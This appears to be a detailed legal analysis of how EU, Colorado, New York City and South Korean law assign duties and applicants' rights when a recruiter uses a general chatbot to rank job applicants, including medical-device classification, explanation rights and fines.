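Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a device that is itself an AI system is high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess it. Most medical AI meets this condition. Under the MDR, software that informs diagnostic decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess it. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* concludes that only a narrow group of devices, such as some in class I, may fall outside the high-risk category.

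The hospital's own assistant may also fall outside the high-risk category. If Article 5(5) exempts it from the normal conformity assessment, no notified body has to examine it, and the AI Act's condition appears not to be met. One could argue instead that the condition depends on the kind of product, because the European Commission writes in its draft that a manufacturer cannot change a system's risk class by choosing an assessment procedure that avoids a notified body. But a hospital that relies on an exemption is not choosing between procedures, so the first reading seems better.

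This question does not arise for the general chatbot, because it is not a medical device and so is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The AI Act's change-of-purpose rule probably cannot change that. Even on the broad reading, the hospital would become a provider only if the chatbot became high-risk, and for diagnosis it would have to become a medical device first. Whether it is a device depends on what its manufacturer intends, and the hospital has not become the manufacturer under the MDR.

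Under the reading that is strictest for a recruiter's employer, the doctor's hospital would therefore have no high-risk duties. The AI Act could then protect an applicant for a warehouse job better than a patient with an unexplained fever.

Other safeguards partly fill the gap. The MDR leaves national law on medical care in place, so the doctor is still responsible for the diagnosis. The doctor also has the training to notice a foolish suggestion, and data protection law covers the patient's records. But none of these rules requires anyone to test how often the chatbot misses a dangerous disease, as a manufacturer would have to do before selling it for diagnosis.

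### The Omnibus and the pending MDR revision

According to Taylor Wessing, the medical technology industry wanted to deal with AI through the MDR alone, and the European Parliament had proposed moving the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. The final Omnibus made that move for machinery but not for medical devices. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe called this "not the outcome" it had sought.

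The industry did get a possible concession. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where AI Act duties may be limited because product law already gives equivalent protection. The provisions it may limit include Article 25. The Commission could therefore decide that Article 16 of the MDR is enough when someone changes the purpose of a certified AI device, although Article 16 gives the new manufacturer no right to the original manufacturer's help.

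The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a separate revision of the MDR still pending at the end of July 2026, could go further by amending Annex I of the AI Act. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes the planned move to Section B of that annex as central to the reform. Article 25 of the AI Act would then no longer apply directly to AI devices, and Article 16 of the MDR alone would govern changes of purpose.

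According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD thinks the AI Act's requirements for these devices would in effect move into Annex I of the MDR. That could matter a good deal to hospitals that build their own tools, because Article 5(5) exempts them from the rest of the MDR but not from Annex I. If the exemption stays the same, a hospital's own diagnostic assistant would have to meet AI requirements that it can probably avoid today. The doctor's chatbot would not have to meet them, because moving the MDR from one section to another does not make a general chatbot a medical device.

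## The same recruiter under laws in Colorado, New York City and South Korea

The EU's AI Act and its medical device law both classify a product by the purpose its maker gives it. A legislature could instead base duties on how an employer uses the product. Laws in Colorado and New York City mostly do this, while South Korea's AI law regulates the companies that supply AI but not most of their customers.

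Suppose the recruiter works in Colorado, New York City or South Korea, with the same 200 CVs and an unmodified general chatbot whose seller has clearly excluded its use for hiring. She again reads only the ten CVs the chatbot picks and invites six of those applicants to interview. In the EU, her employer would probably have no high-risk duties, though on the broad reading it would have all the duties of a provider.

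### Colorado's 2024 Act and its replacement

Colorado's first general AI law, Senate Bill 24-205 of May 2024, divided duties between developers and deployers, roughly as the EU does between providers and deployers. But whether a system was high-risk depended on its role in an actual decision about someone, such as whether to hire them, and not on the purpose its developer had declared. The system only had to be a "substantial factor" in the decision. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that this meant assisting the decision and being capable of altering it.

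The 2024 Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It excluded chatbots with a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless someone used one as a substantial factor in such a decision. The recruiter's employer would therefore have been a deployer, whatever the seller had written. The employer would have needed a risk management policy and impact assessments, but legislators later dropped both duties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It would not have become a developer, because that required a deliberate change to the system that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, and a prompt does not change the system.

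Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). A Colorado bill to create an exception to the definition of a developer did not become law. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued over the Act, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold.

On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the 2024 Act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Most of the new law, apparently including the repeal of the old one, takes effect only in January, six months after the old Act was due to start. Nobody appears to be enforcing either law against employers in December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit might delay the new law as well,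 but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline.

### When a ranking counts in Colorado

The new law keeps the two roles. It covers automated decision-making technology used "to materially influence a consequential decision", such as selecting people for jobs. A deployer is anyone doing business in Colorado who deploys this technology. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in draft in August, defines "deploy" as using the technology in a way that materially influences such a decision. The definition does not mention authorisation, so the fact that the recruiter acted on her own initiative may not help the employer.

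A tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a "de minimis", or negligible, factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending people. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two definitions of a negligible factor. Under the stricter one, only a trifling or incidental factor would be negligible. Under the other, a factor could be negligible if independent information played a significantly larger role. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw reports that a revised draft of 6 October adopts the second definition.

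Both versions of the draft presume material influence in certain cases. The output must concern the person, the decision-maker must have seen it or received only what it let through, and the decision must be consistent with it. The presumption affects the 200 applicants differently:

- **The 190 whose CVs nobody opened.** The chatbot screened them out and the recruiter rejected them, so the presumption applies. The employer cannot rebut it by showing that she reviewed other information about them, because she reviewed none.
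- **The four she read and rejected.** The chatbot had recommended them, so her decision was not consistent with its output. The presumption does not apply.
- **The six she invited.** The presumption applies, but they have not suffered the adverse outcome that would entitle them to an explanation.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it also applies to a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. The objection is fair for a recruiter who reads all 200 CVs, but it does not help an employer whose recruiter read only ten. Even the recruiter who read them all could rebut the presumption by showing that she had done so.

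Colorado's law excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review, so it would probably not cover a recruiter who asked the chatbot only for summaries under fixed headings.

### Colorado's exclusion for chatbots

It is unclear whether the law covers the recruiter's chatbot at all. The law excludes technology that communicates with consumers, including employees, in natural language to answer questions or generate content. The exclusion applies only if the technology is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in one.

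The seller in this example can meet the second condition if its policy also rules out other consequential decisions, such as those on lending and housing. Whether it meets the first condition depends on whose intention counts. If only the seller's intention counts, the law does not cover the chatbot and places no duties on the employer. If the recruiter is "a person" who intended to use the chatbot for hiring, the exclusion does not apply and her employer is a deployer.

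The drafting history somewhat supports counting the recruiter. The exclusion came from a Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) framework that referred only to technology "intended to be used" in a consequential decision. The enacted text adds "by a person". Elsewhere in the law, legislators wrote "by the developer" when they meant the seller's intention.

On the other hand, a chatbot usually influences a hiring decision because somebody meant to use it for hiring. If that person's intention were enough, the exclusion would almost never apply when anyone needed it, and the seller's policy would make no difference. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complained that the words "configured" and "intended" leave great uncertainty for sellers whose customers decide on their own to use a general chatbot for such decisions.

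The wording slightly favours the view that the recruiter's intention counts, and an employer would be unwise to rely on the exclusion. Although the law's definitions focus on how a system is used, whether the law applies may still depend on the seller's usage policy. If that policy clearly bans use in hiring, the employer might fall outside Colorado's law altogether, whereas in the EU the same ban puts the employer at risk of being treated as the provider.

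### What the employer and the seller owe in Colorado

If the employer is a deployer, it must tell applicants before it uses such technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the tool's role and explain how the applicant can get more information, correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. It has to offer that reconsideration only as far as is commercially reasonable. It must keep records for three years.

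The August draft contains an example very close to the recruiter's case. In it, an employer uses a covered tool to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview and sends notices to the other 77. By the same logic, the recruiter's employer would owe 190 people an explanation.

The employer would already have missed the first duty, to give notice, because it didn't know it had anything to announce. A missing notice is easier to correct than the conformity assessment that an EU provider would have missed. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and he or she must normally give the employer 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible. That rule lasts until 2030 and does not protect employers that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly.

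The seller has no such duties. A developer must supply documentation only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions. In a discrimination case, a developer is likewise liable only for uses it intended, documented or marketed, and the deployer is responsible for its own decision to go beyond them. The seller's declared purpose therefore protects the seller even if it does not affect the employer's role.

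This leaves the employer with little information. Under the August draft, a deployer breaks the law if it cannot explain how the tool influenced the decision. Few employers could explain why a general chatbot preferred one CV to another, so this duty might do more than any other to stop them from using one to rank applicants.

The employer would not take on the developer's role under the new law, because the recruiter has not modified the tool. The law defines a modification as "a deliberate change made to an ADMT" (automated decision-making technology) that materially changes its intended, documented or contracted use. Even a company that builds its own ranking tool is not a developer if it uses the tool internally and does not make it available to others. In the EU, the same company would be a provider with the full set of duties.

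### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, applies to employers and employment agencies and has no separate role for developers or providers. They may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and gender bias within the past year. They must also publish the results and notify candidates.

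The definition covers computational processes derived from machine learning or similar methods that issue a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. The employer must use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city has interpreted this requirement narrowly. FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, explains that the output must be the only criterion or the most significant one, or must override a human decision.

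The recruiter's ranking meets this test. A list of ten names is a simplified output, and it was the only criterion applied to the other 190 applicants. The law's application depends on what the employer used the output for, not on the purpose the seller declared. The employer needed an audit before the recruiter typed the prompt and is in breach without one.

Getting an audit would be difficult. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* defines as each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 100 of the applicants are men and 100 are women, and the chatbot picks six men and four women:

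- **Selection rate for men:** 6 ÷ 100 = 6%
- **Selection rate for women:** 4 ÷ 100 = 4%
- **Impact ratio for women:** 4% ÷ 6% ≈ 0.67

Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. But with ten places and two groups of equal size, any split other than five and five gives a ratio below 0.80. One ranking is therefore almost no evidence of whether the chatbot is biased. An auditor would need many rankings made in the same way, and a recruiter who rewords her prompt for every vacancy doesn't produce them.

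An employer could avoid the law by giving the chatbot's ranking less weight. If the recruiter read every CV and treated the ranking as less important than relevant experience, the chatbot would probably not be a covered tool. The employer initially decides for itself whether the tool is covered, and it has an obvious incentive to conclude that the ranking was only one consideration among several.

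### How employers judged their own coverage

Two investigations have examined how this works in practice. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, looking as a job applicant might for the audit reports and notices the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

An employer that published nothing may have broken the law, but it may also have used no such tool, or used one and decided that people still had the main say. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so the figures do not show that 95% of the employers violated the law. The study calls the result "null compliance" for this reason. The finding reflects the law's design, because an employer that decides the law does not apply to it leaves nothing for an applicant or researcher to check.

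Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The recruiter's employer would be another with no notice or audit to find, and if it did not know she was using AI, it would sincerely believe it had nothing to post.

The second investigation was an audit of the city's enforcement, which the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

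DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". The 17 instances were only potential breaches, and some companies may account for more than one. But the gap between one and 17 is too large for disagreements over borderline cases to explain.

The comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, notes that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. This means it struggled most to find the employers that had done least to comply. The city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, which would benefit their firm, DCI Consulting, because it carries out bias audits. Better handling of complaints should help with companies that run a hiring product.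 It is less likely to uncover a recruiter using a chatbot, since applicants are unlikely to complain about a ranking they don't know about.

### South Korea's operators and users

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's guide *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act's category of "high-impact" AI includes hiring. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of such AI must assess before deployment whether their system is high-impact, provide a meaningful explanation of its results and main criteria, adopt a plan to protect users, and arrange human oversight.

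Ranking applicants is clearly the kind of task these rules address. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the ministry's guideline on high-impact AI includes criteria and examples for recruitment. But the duties bind only an "AI business operator". IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, says the term means any entity engaged in business related to the AI industry.

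According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, this normally does not include a large employer that uses AI throughout its business, though a broad reading might. The Act distinguishes operators from users, who receive AI products or services, and does not regulate users. The recruiter's employer receives a chatbot from its seller, so it is a user and has no high-impact duties.

Critics attacked this result while the decree was still a draft. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports their complaint that hospitals using AI for diagnosis, companies using it for hiring and banks using it for loans would not have to explain that use. The government classed them as users rather than "user-operators" with legal duties. Shin & Kim's description of the Act and the final decree suggests that the government kept this classification.

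IAPP expects the ministry's guidance to evolve, so some details could change. But guidelines rank below the Act, the decree and the ministry's notices. If the Act itself excludes users, as Shin & Kim describe it, a new guideline could not turn ordinary employers into operators.

The seller's declared purpose may affect whether its chatbot counts as high-impact. According to the Korean law firm BKL, the guidelines assess risk in light of a system's purpose, functions and usage context. A seller that excludes hiring therefore has a good argument that its chatbot is not high-impact, though "usage context" might count against it if many customers were known to ignore the exclusion. The employer would still be a user even if the seller advertised the chatbot for ranking applicants, whereas in the EU the employer would then become the deployer of a high-risk system.

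The division also has an odd effect on who is protected. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article that translates the Act's name differently, discusses the ministry's rules under the heading "Tweaking Who Protects Whom". If the chatbot were high-impact, the seller's plan would have to protect the chatbot's users. The user here is the employer rather than the applicant, who has the most to lose but has never used the chatbot.

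A recruitment agency that used AI to rank applicants for other companies would probably be an operator, because it would be supplying an AI service as well as receiving one. An employer that uses AI to rank its own applicants does not supply an AI service to others, however often it does this.

### Duties that follow use and duties that follow purpose

Under the two American laws, unlike the EU's classification rules, the recruiter's own part in the decision matters. If she had read all 200 CVs and used the chatbot only to check her shortlist, New York's law would probably not apply, and in Colorado her employer could rebut the presumption. California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, give a person's role the most weight. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only when a covered business makes a significant decision without human involvement.

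Basing employers' duties on how AI is used gives them a reason to review applications properly. It also makes those duties depend on what one recruiter did at her desk, and New York's experience shows that an authority can see little of that. A test based on the seller's purpose is easier to check, because much of the evidence is on the seller's website, but that evidence may have nothing to do with what happened to the 190 applicants.

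Colorado's duties are also small enough that it is reasonable to impose them as soon as someone uses a chatbot for hiring. An employer can post a notice and have a person reconsider a rejection without the seller's help. The EU's deployer duties are similar in this respect, and the EU could also have made them apply upon use.

| Law | Who has the duties | What triggers them | Does the seller's declared purpose matter? | Result for the recruiter's employer |
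|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 for hiring | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | An intended purpose on the Annex III list | Yes, it normally decides the classification | If the seller excludes hiring, probably no high-risk duties, but a provider's duties on the broad reading; if the seller does not, a deployer's duties |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers | Use that materially influences a consequential decision | For the seller's duties, yes; for the employer's, only if the chatbot exclusion depends on it | Probably a deployer's duties to notify, explain and reconsider |
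| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | Use of the output as the only or main criterion, or to override a person | No | Needs a bias audit, published results and notices |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, from 22 January 2026 | AI business operators | Supplying high-impact AI | Probably for the seller, but not for the employer | No high-impact duties, because it is a user |

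## A rejected applicant seeks an explanation

Colorado's law would entitle most of the recruiter's rejected applicants to an explanation within 30 days. In the EU, what an applicant can demand depends partly on the employer's role under the AI Act, and she cannot see all the documents that determine that role.

Suppose she is one of the 190 people whose CVs the recruiter never opened. She received her rejection on a Sunday evening, two hours after the deadline, and she suspects that a chatbot ranked her. It is January 2028, so the high-risk rules apply to hiring.

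They may still not apply to this chatbot, because of the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027. According to Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption depends on when the first unit was placed on the market. A chatbot launched in 2026 could therefore be exempt even for an employer that licensed it in 2028. This example assumes that the seller has since replaced the model and that the replacement ended the exemption.

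### Notice, explanation and complaint

If the chatbot was high-risk before the recruiter used it, the employer is a deployer. Article 26(11) then requires the employer to tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. The article sets no form or deadline for this notice, and it does not require the employer to name the product or say where an applicant ranked. A sentence in the job advertisement might be enough.

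To learn more, she would have to rely on Article 86. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (except for critical infrastructure). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She could cite her right to equal treatment. The employer would then have to give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it would not have to reconsider her application.

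An employer that has become the provider is still a deployer, so the applicant has the same two rights. A provider's extra duties could help her indirectly, because an employer that had tested the chatbot for hiring would know something about how it ranks people. But an employer that became the provider through one recruiter's prompt will not have tested it.

If the employer has no high-risk duties, the applicant loses both rights. The Act's general transparency rules do not replace them. Those rules mainly cover people who deal with an AI system directly or see certain AI-generated content, and she has never used the chatbot.

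She can complain in all three cases. Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle her to an investigation or a decision. When the employer has no high-risk duties, she would also have to argue that someone had classified the chatbot wrongly, probably without seeing its technical documentation.

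| Right | Employer is provider and deployer | Employer is only a deployer | Employer has no high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice under Article 26(11) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explanation under Article 86 | Yes, unless other EU law already gives her one | Yes, unless other EU law already gives her one | No |
| Complaint under Article 85 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but she would have to dispute the classification |
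| Access to her data under the GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation under the GDPR if no person really decided | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Data protection law

The last three rights do not depend on the AI Act. Recital 170 of the Act (European Commission, *Recital 170*) confirms that existing remedies remain available alongside the new right to complain.

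Under Article 15 of the GDPR, she can ask the employer for a copy of her data and the names of the recipients it was disclosed to. The reply, normally due within a month, could include a stored ranking or the name of the chatbot's seller. If the recruiter used a private account or deleted the conversation, the employer may have little to hand over.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. The employer will probably say that its recruiter made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered a similar argument about a German credit agency, which calculated how likely people were to repay a loan but left lending decisions to its customers. The Court held in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise a rejected borrower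 could get no explanation from either company, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The applicant's case looks at least as strong. The recruiter relied only on the chatbot's list when she rejected the 190, and the employer was responsible for both the ranking and the rejection. The same argument would probably fail for the four applicants whose CVs she read before rejecting them.

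Article 22 allows an automated decision that is necessary for entering into a contract, provided that the person affected can contest it and have a human review it. In guidelines that predate *SCHUFA*, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need to sift them automatically. The case for necessity is much weaker with 200 CVs, which a recruiter could read in a day or two.

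If Article 22 applies, Article 15 also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

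An employer that used a general chatbot would struggle to produce such an explanation. It could ask the chatbot why it left the applicant out, but the answer would be newly generated text, not a record of how it ranked the applicants. The employer would do better to change details of her CV and rerun the ranking several times, because the output can vary. It would need the original prompt, the other 199 CVs and the same version of the model to do this.

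### Where losing Article 86 matters most

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already give the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that Article 86 matters only when the GDPR provides no explanation. The GDPR probably already entitles the applicant whose CV nobody opened to an explanation, so Article 86 may add little for her.

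Article 86 is more useful to applicants when a person used a chatbot to help decide on the rejection. Suppose the recruiter had read every CV alongside the chatbot's ranking. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not apply unless she followed the ranking almost automatically, but Article 86 would apply if she based her decision partly on the ranking.

An employer using a high-risk chatbot would therefore find it hard to avoid explaining its decision. Showing that the recruiter made a real decision weakens the applicant's claim under the GDPR, but the employer still has to answer under Article 86. If the chatbot is not high-risk, the same defence may end the matter. The applicant may also lose the right to be told that a chatbot was used, since the GDPR requires employers to tell people about solely automated decisions but has no equivalent rule for every tool that assists a recruiter.

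The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not state this, but the Court of Justice read a similar aim into the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and could do the same here. If it did, an explanation that said only "we used AI to support our selection" would be inadequate.

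### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus on AI left the GDPR largely alone, but the European Commission proposed changes to it in a companion law in November 2025. In May, the law firm Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) described that proposal as considerably more contested than the AI one. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that governments were still working on a revised compromise text later that month. By June the two proposals had "diverged sharply", according to the law and economics blog Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The proposed amendments were therefore not yet law in mid-2026, but some version could be in force by the time the applicant receives her rejection.

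One of the Commission's original proposals would let a company refuse her access request, or charge for it, if she was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. An employer might say this of an applicant collecting evidence for a discrimination claim. The campaign group Liberties objects that the proposed changes would make it harder for people to see the data companies hold about them.

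The other proposal would allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would weaken the argument that automation was unnecessary because the recruiter could have read the 200 CVs.

### Equality law and silent employers

Discrimination law applies whether the recruiter used a chatbot, a spreadsheet or her own judgement, but rejected applicants have difficulty getting evidence. Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin in her forties, applied twice for a software developer's job at a German company. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason, and she suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin.

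In *Meister* (C-415/10, April 2012), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not entitle a rejected applicant to know whether the employer had hired someone else. However, a national court could treat a complete refusal to give information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. If the facts together are strong enough, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate.

An employer that refuses to say whether a chatbot ranked its applicants takes a similar risk. Its silence would probably not be enough by itself, so the applicant would also want to show, for example, that her qualifications clearly matched the advertisement. If the employer ignored a duty to tell her about the chatbot, a court might give its silence more weight, though *Meister* does not address this.

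Equality law does not protect her from a ranking that is merely bad. If the chatbot overlooked her experience because her CV had two columns, she may have lost the job unfairly without suffering discrimination. National law could do more, because Article 2(11) of the AI Act, in the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, lets countries adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. A country might require employers to disclose every AI tool they use in hiring, although "workers" may not include applicants.

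### How an authority would learn of the ranking

The EU has a mostly public database of high-risk systems, but the recruiter's employer will probably not be in it. The European Commission's *Article 49* page shows that the duty to register falls mainly on providers. The Commission's guidance on the database, *Frequently Asked Questions*, confirms that deployers have to register their use only if they are public bodies or act for one.

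A private employer that is only a deployer therefore registers nothing, and one that has become a provider through a prompt it does not know about is unlikely to register anything either.

The Omnibus, the European Union's amending regulation, deletes two items from the database entries for systems whose providers claim the Article 6(3) exemption. One was a short summary of the provider's reasons for considering its system exempt. An applicant who consults the database will still see which exemption the provider claims, but will no longer see those reasons. Authorities can still ask the provider for its full assessment.

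Another possible source is deployers' reports of serious incidents. Under the Act, these incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the employer discovered that the chatbot was marking women down, it would probably have to report this. But it would first have to look for the bias and accept that the chatbot was high-risk.

The seller may know no more than the authority, since a new provider has no express duty to notify the seller. The seller may find out only when the employer asks for documents, and an employer that ignored the seller's ban on using the system for hiring has a good reason not to ask.

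The recruiter's use of AI therefore seems most likely to be discovered through a complaint from an applicant or a tip from a colleague. The Commission's AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool, but according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, it is for people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models or of systems that the AI Office supervises. The recruiter's colleague may not qualify.

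An equality body could also investigate. Under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can ask the market surveillance authority for documents created under the AI Act, and the authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This works well for a hiring tool with a full technical file, but an employer without high-risk duties will have no such documents, so the equality body would have to rely on its powers under national law.

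### The procedure for misclassified systems

Article 80 sets out a procedure for systems that may be high-risk even though their provider has classified them as not high-risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 80* page, a market surveillance authority must evaluate such a system if it has sufficient reason to doubt the classification. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline, and the provider faces a fine for missing it.

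The procedure suits a company that sells CV software and wrongly claims that it does only preparatory work. It fits the recruiter's chatbot less well, because Article 80 covers systems that the provider has classified as not high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)". The seller of a general chatbot has not claimed that exemption. It says that Annex III never covered the chatbot, because hiring is outside the chatbot's purpose. The employer has probably not classified the chatbot either.

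The title of Article 80 refers more broadly to classification "in application of Annex III", which might support a wider reading of the article. Without that reading, an authority would have to use its general powers to investigate and correct breaches of the Act. Those powers may well be sufficient, but the applicant could not cite a procedure designed for cases like hers.

### The AI Office or a national authority

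The applicant also has to find the right authority. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model behind them. The European Commission's *Article 75* page lists exceptions, including medical devices, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but not hiring. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, which according to PPC Land include LinkedIn.

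This responsibility covers the providers of those systems. It extends to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group, so the division of work depends on the employer's role:

- **The employer is only a deployer.** A national authority deals with the missing notice or explanation. If the seller developed both the chatbot and its model, the AI Office deals with the seller's failure to assess the chatbot. If the seller uses another company's model, a national authority normally supervises the seller too.
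- **The employer is the provider.** A national authority probably supervises it in both roles, because the employer and the model's developer are different companies.
- **The employer has no high-risk duties.** No authority can enforce them against it. But that conclusion may depend on whether the seller has effectively excluded hiring, and the AI Office may be the one to judge that.

The middle case is less certain than it should be. Under Article 75, supervision depends on whether the same provider "developed" both the model and the system. An employer whose recruiter changed a chatbot's purpose has developed neither. On a literal reading, the chatbot's model and software would still come from one developer, so the AI Office would supervise the employer as the new provider, even though the employer may never have written any code.

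Comparing the model's provider with the system's current provider makes more sense, because the AI Office has no obvious reason to supervise a furniture company's personnel department. Under either reading, a national authority supervises a company that builds its own hiring tool on another company's model.

A national authority that suspects a seller under the AI Office's supervision can ask the AI Office to assess the case, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. If a national investigation of a high-risk system stalls because the model's developer withholds information, the AI Office can enforce access and must supply the relevant information within 30 days. Article 75(2) also requires authorities to work with the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system is non-compliant and deployers can use it directly for a high-risk purpose, as they can with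 most workplace chatbots, even when the seller excludes such uses.

The applicant may not know who made the chatbot, let alone its model. The AI Office's online form accepts complaints only about systems that the Office supervises. She could not use the form anonymously and would have to describe the alleged infringement in detail. If her complaint belonged with a national authority, the AI Office could refer it there with her consent.

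### Fines

An employer that breaches a deployer's duties under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of a provider's duties under Article 16, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* page. An employer that counts as a provider has more duties it could breach, but the maximum fine for each breach is no higher. The Omnibus extended this maximum to breaches of the seller's duty to help a new provider.

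For small and medium-sized firms and, since the Omnibus, those in the next size category, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. An employer in one of these categories with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million, while a larger employer with the same turnover could be fined up to €15 million.

Actual fines should usually be much lower. Authorities must consider how many people the infringement affected, how much harm they suffered, and whether the employer reported it and helped to put it right. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is a separate infringement, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, so an employer that carelessly tells an authority it uses no AI in hiring could make its position worse. Each country decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

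The GDPR sets a higher maximum fine, €20 million or 4% of turnover, for violating people's data rights. An employer that ignored the applicant's request for access to her data could in theory face a larger fine than one that failed to tell her about a high-risk system.

Article 86 is not on the list of provisions with a €15 million ceiling on fines. National law must provide some penalty for an employer that refuses to explain its decision, but the AI Act does not set the amount. The AI Office can apply the €15 million or 3% ceiling to any infringement by a company it supervises, even one not on the list. If the literal reading of "developed" were right, an employer that had become the provider of a chatbot could face that ceiling for refusing the applicant an explanation, while one that was only a deployer would face the penalty set by its own country.
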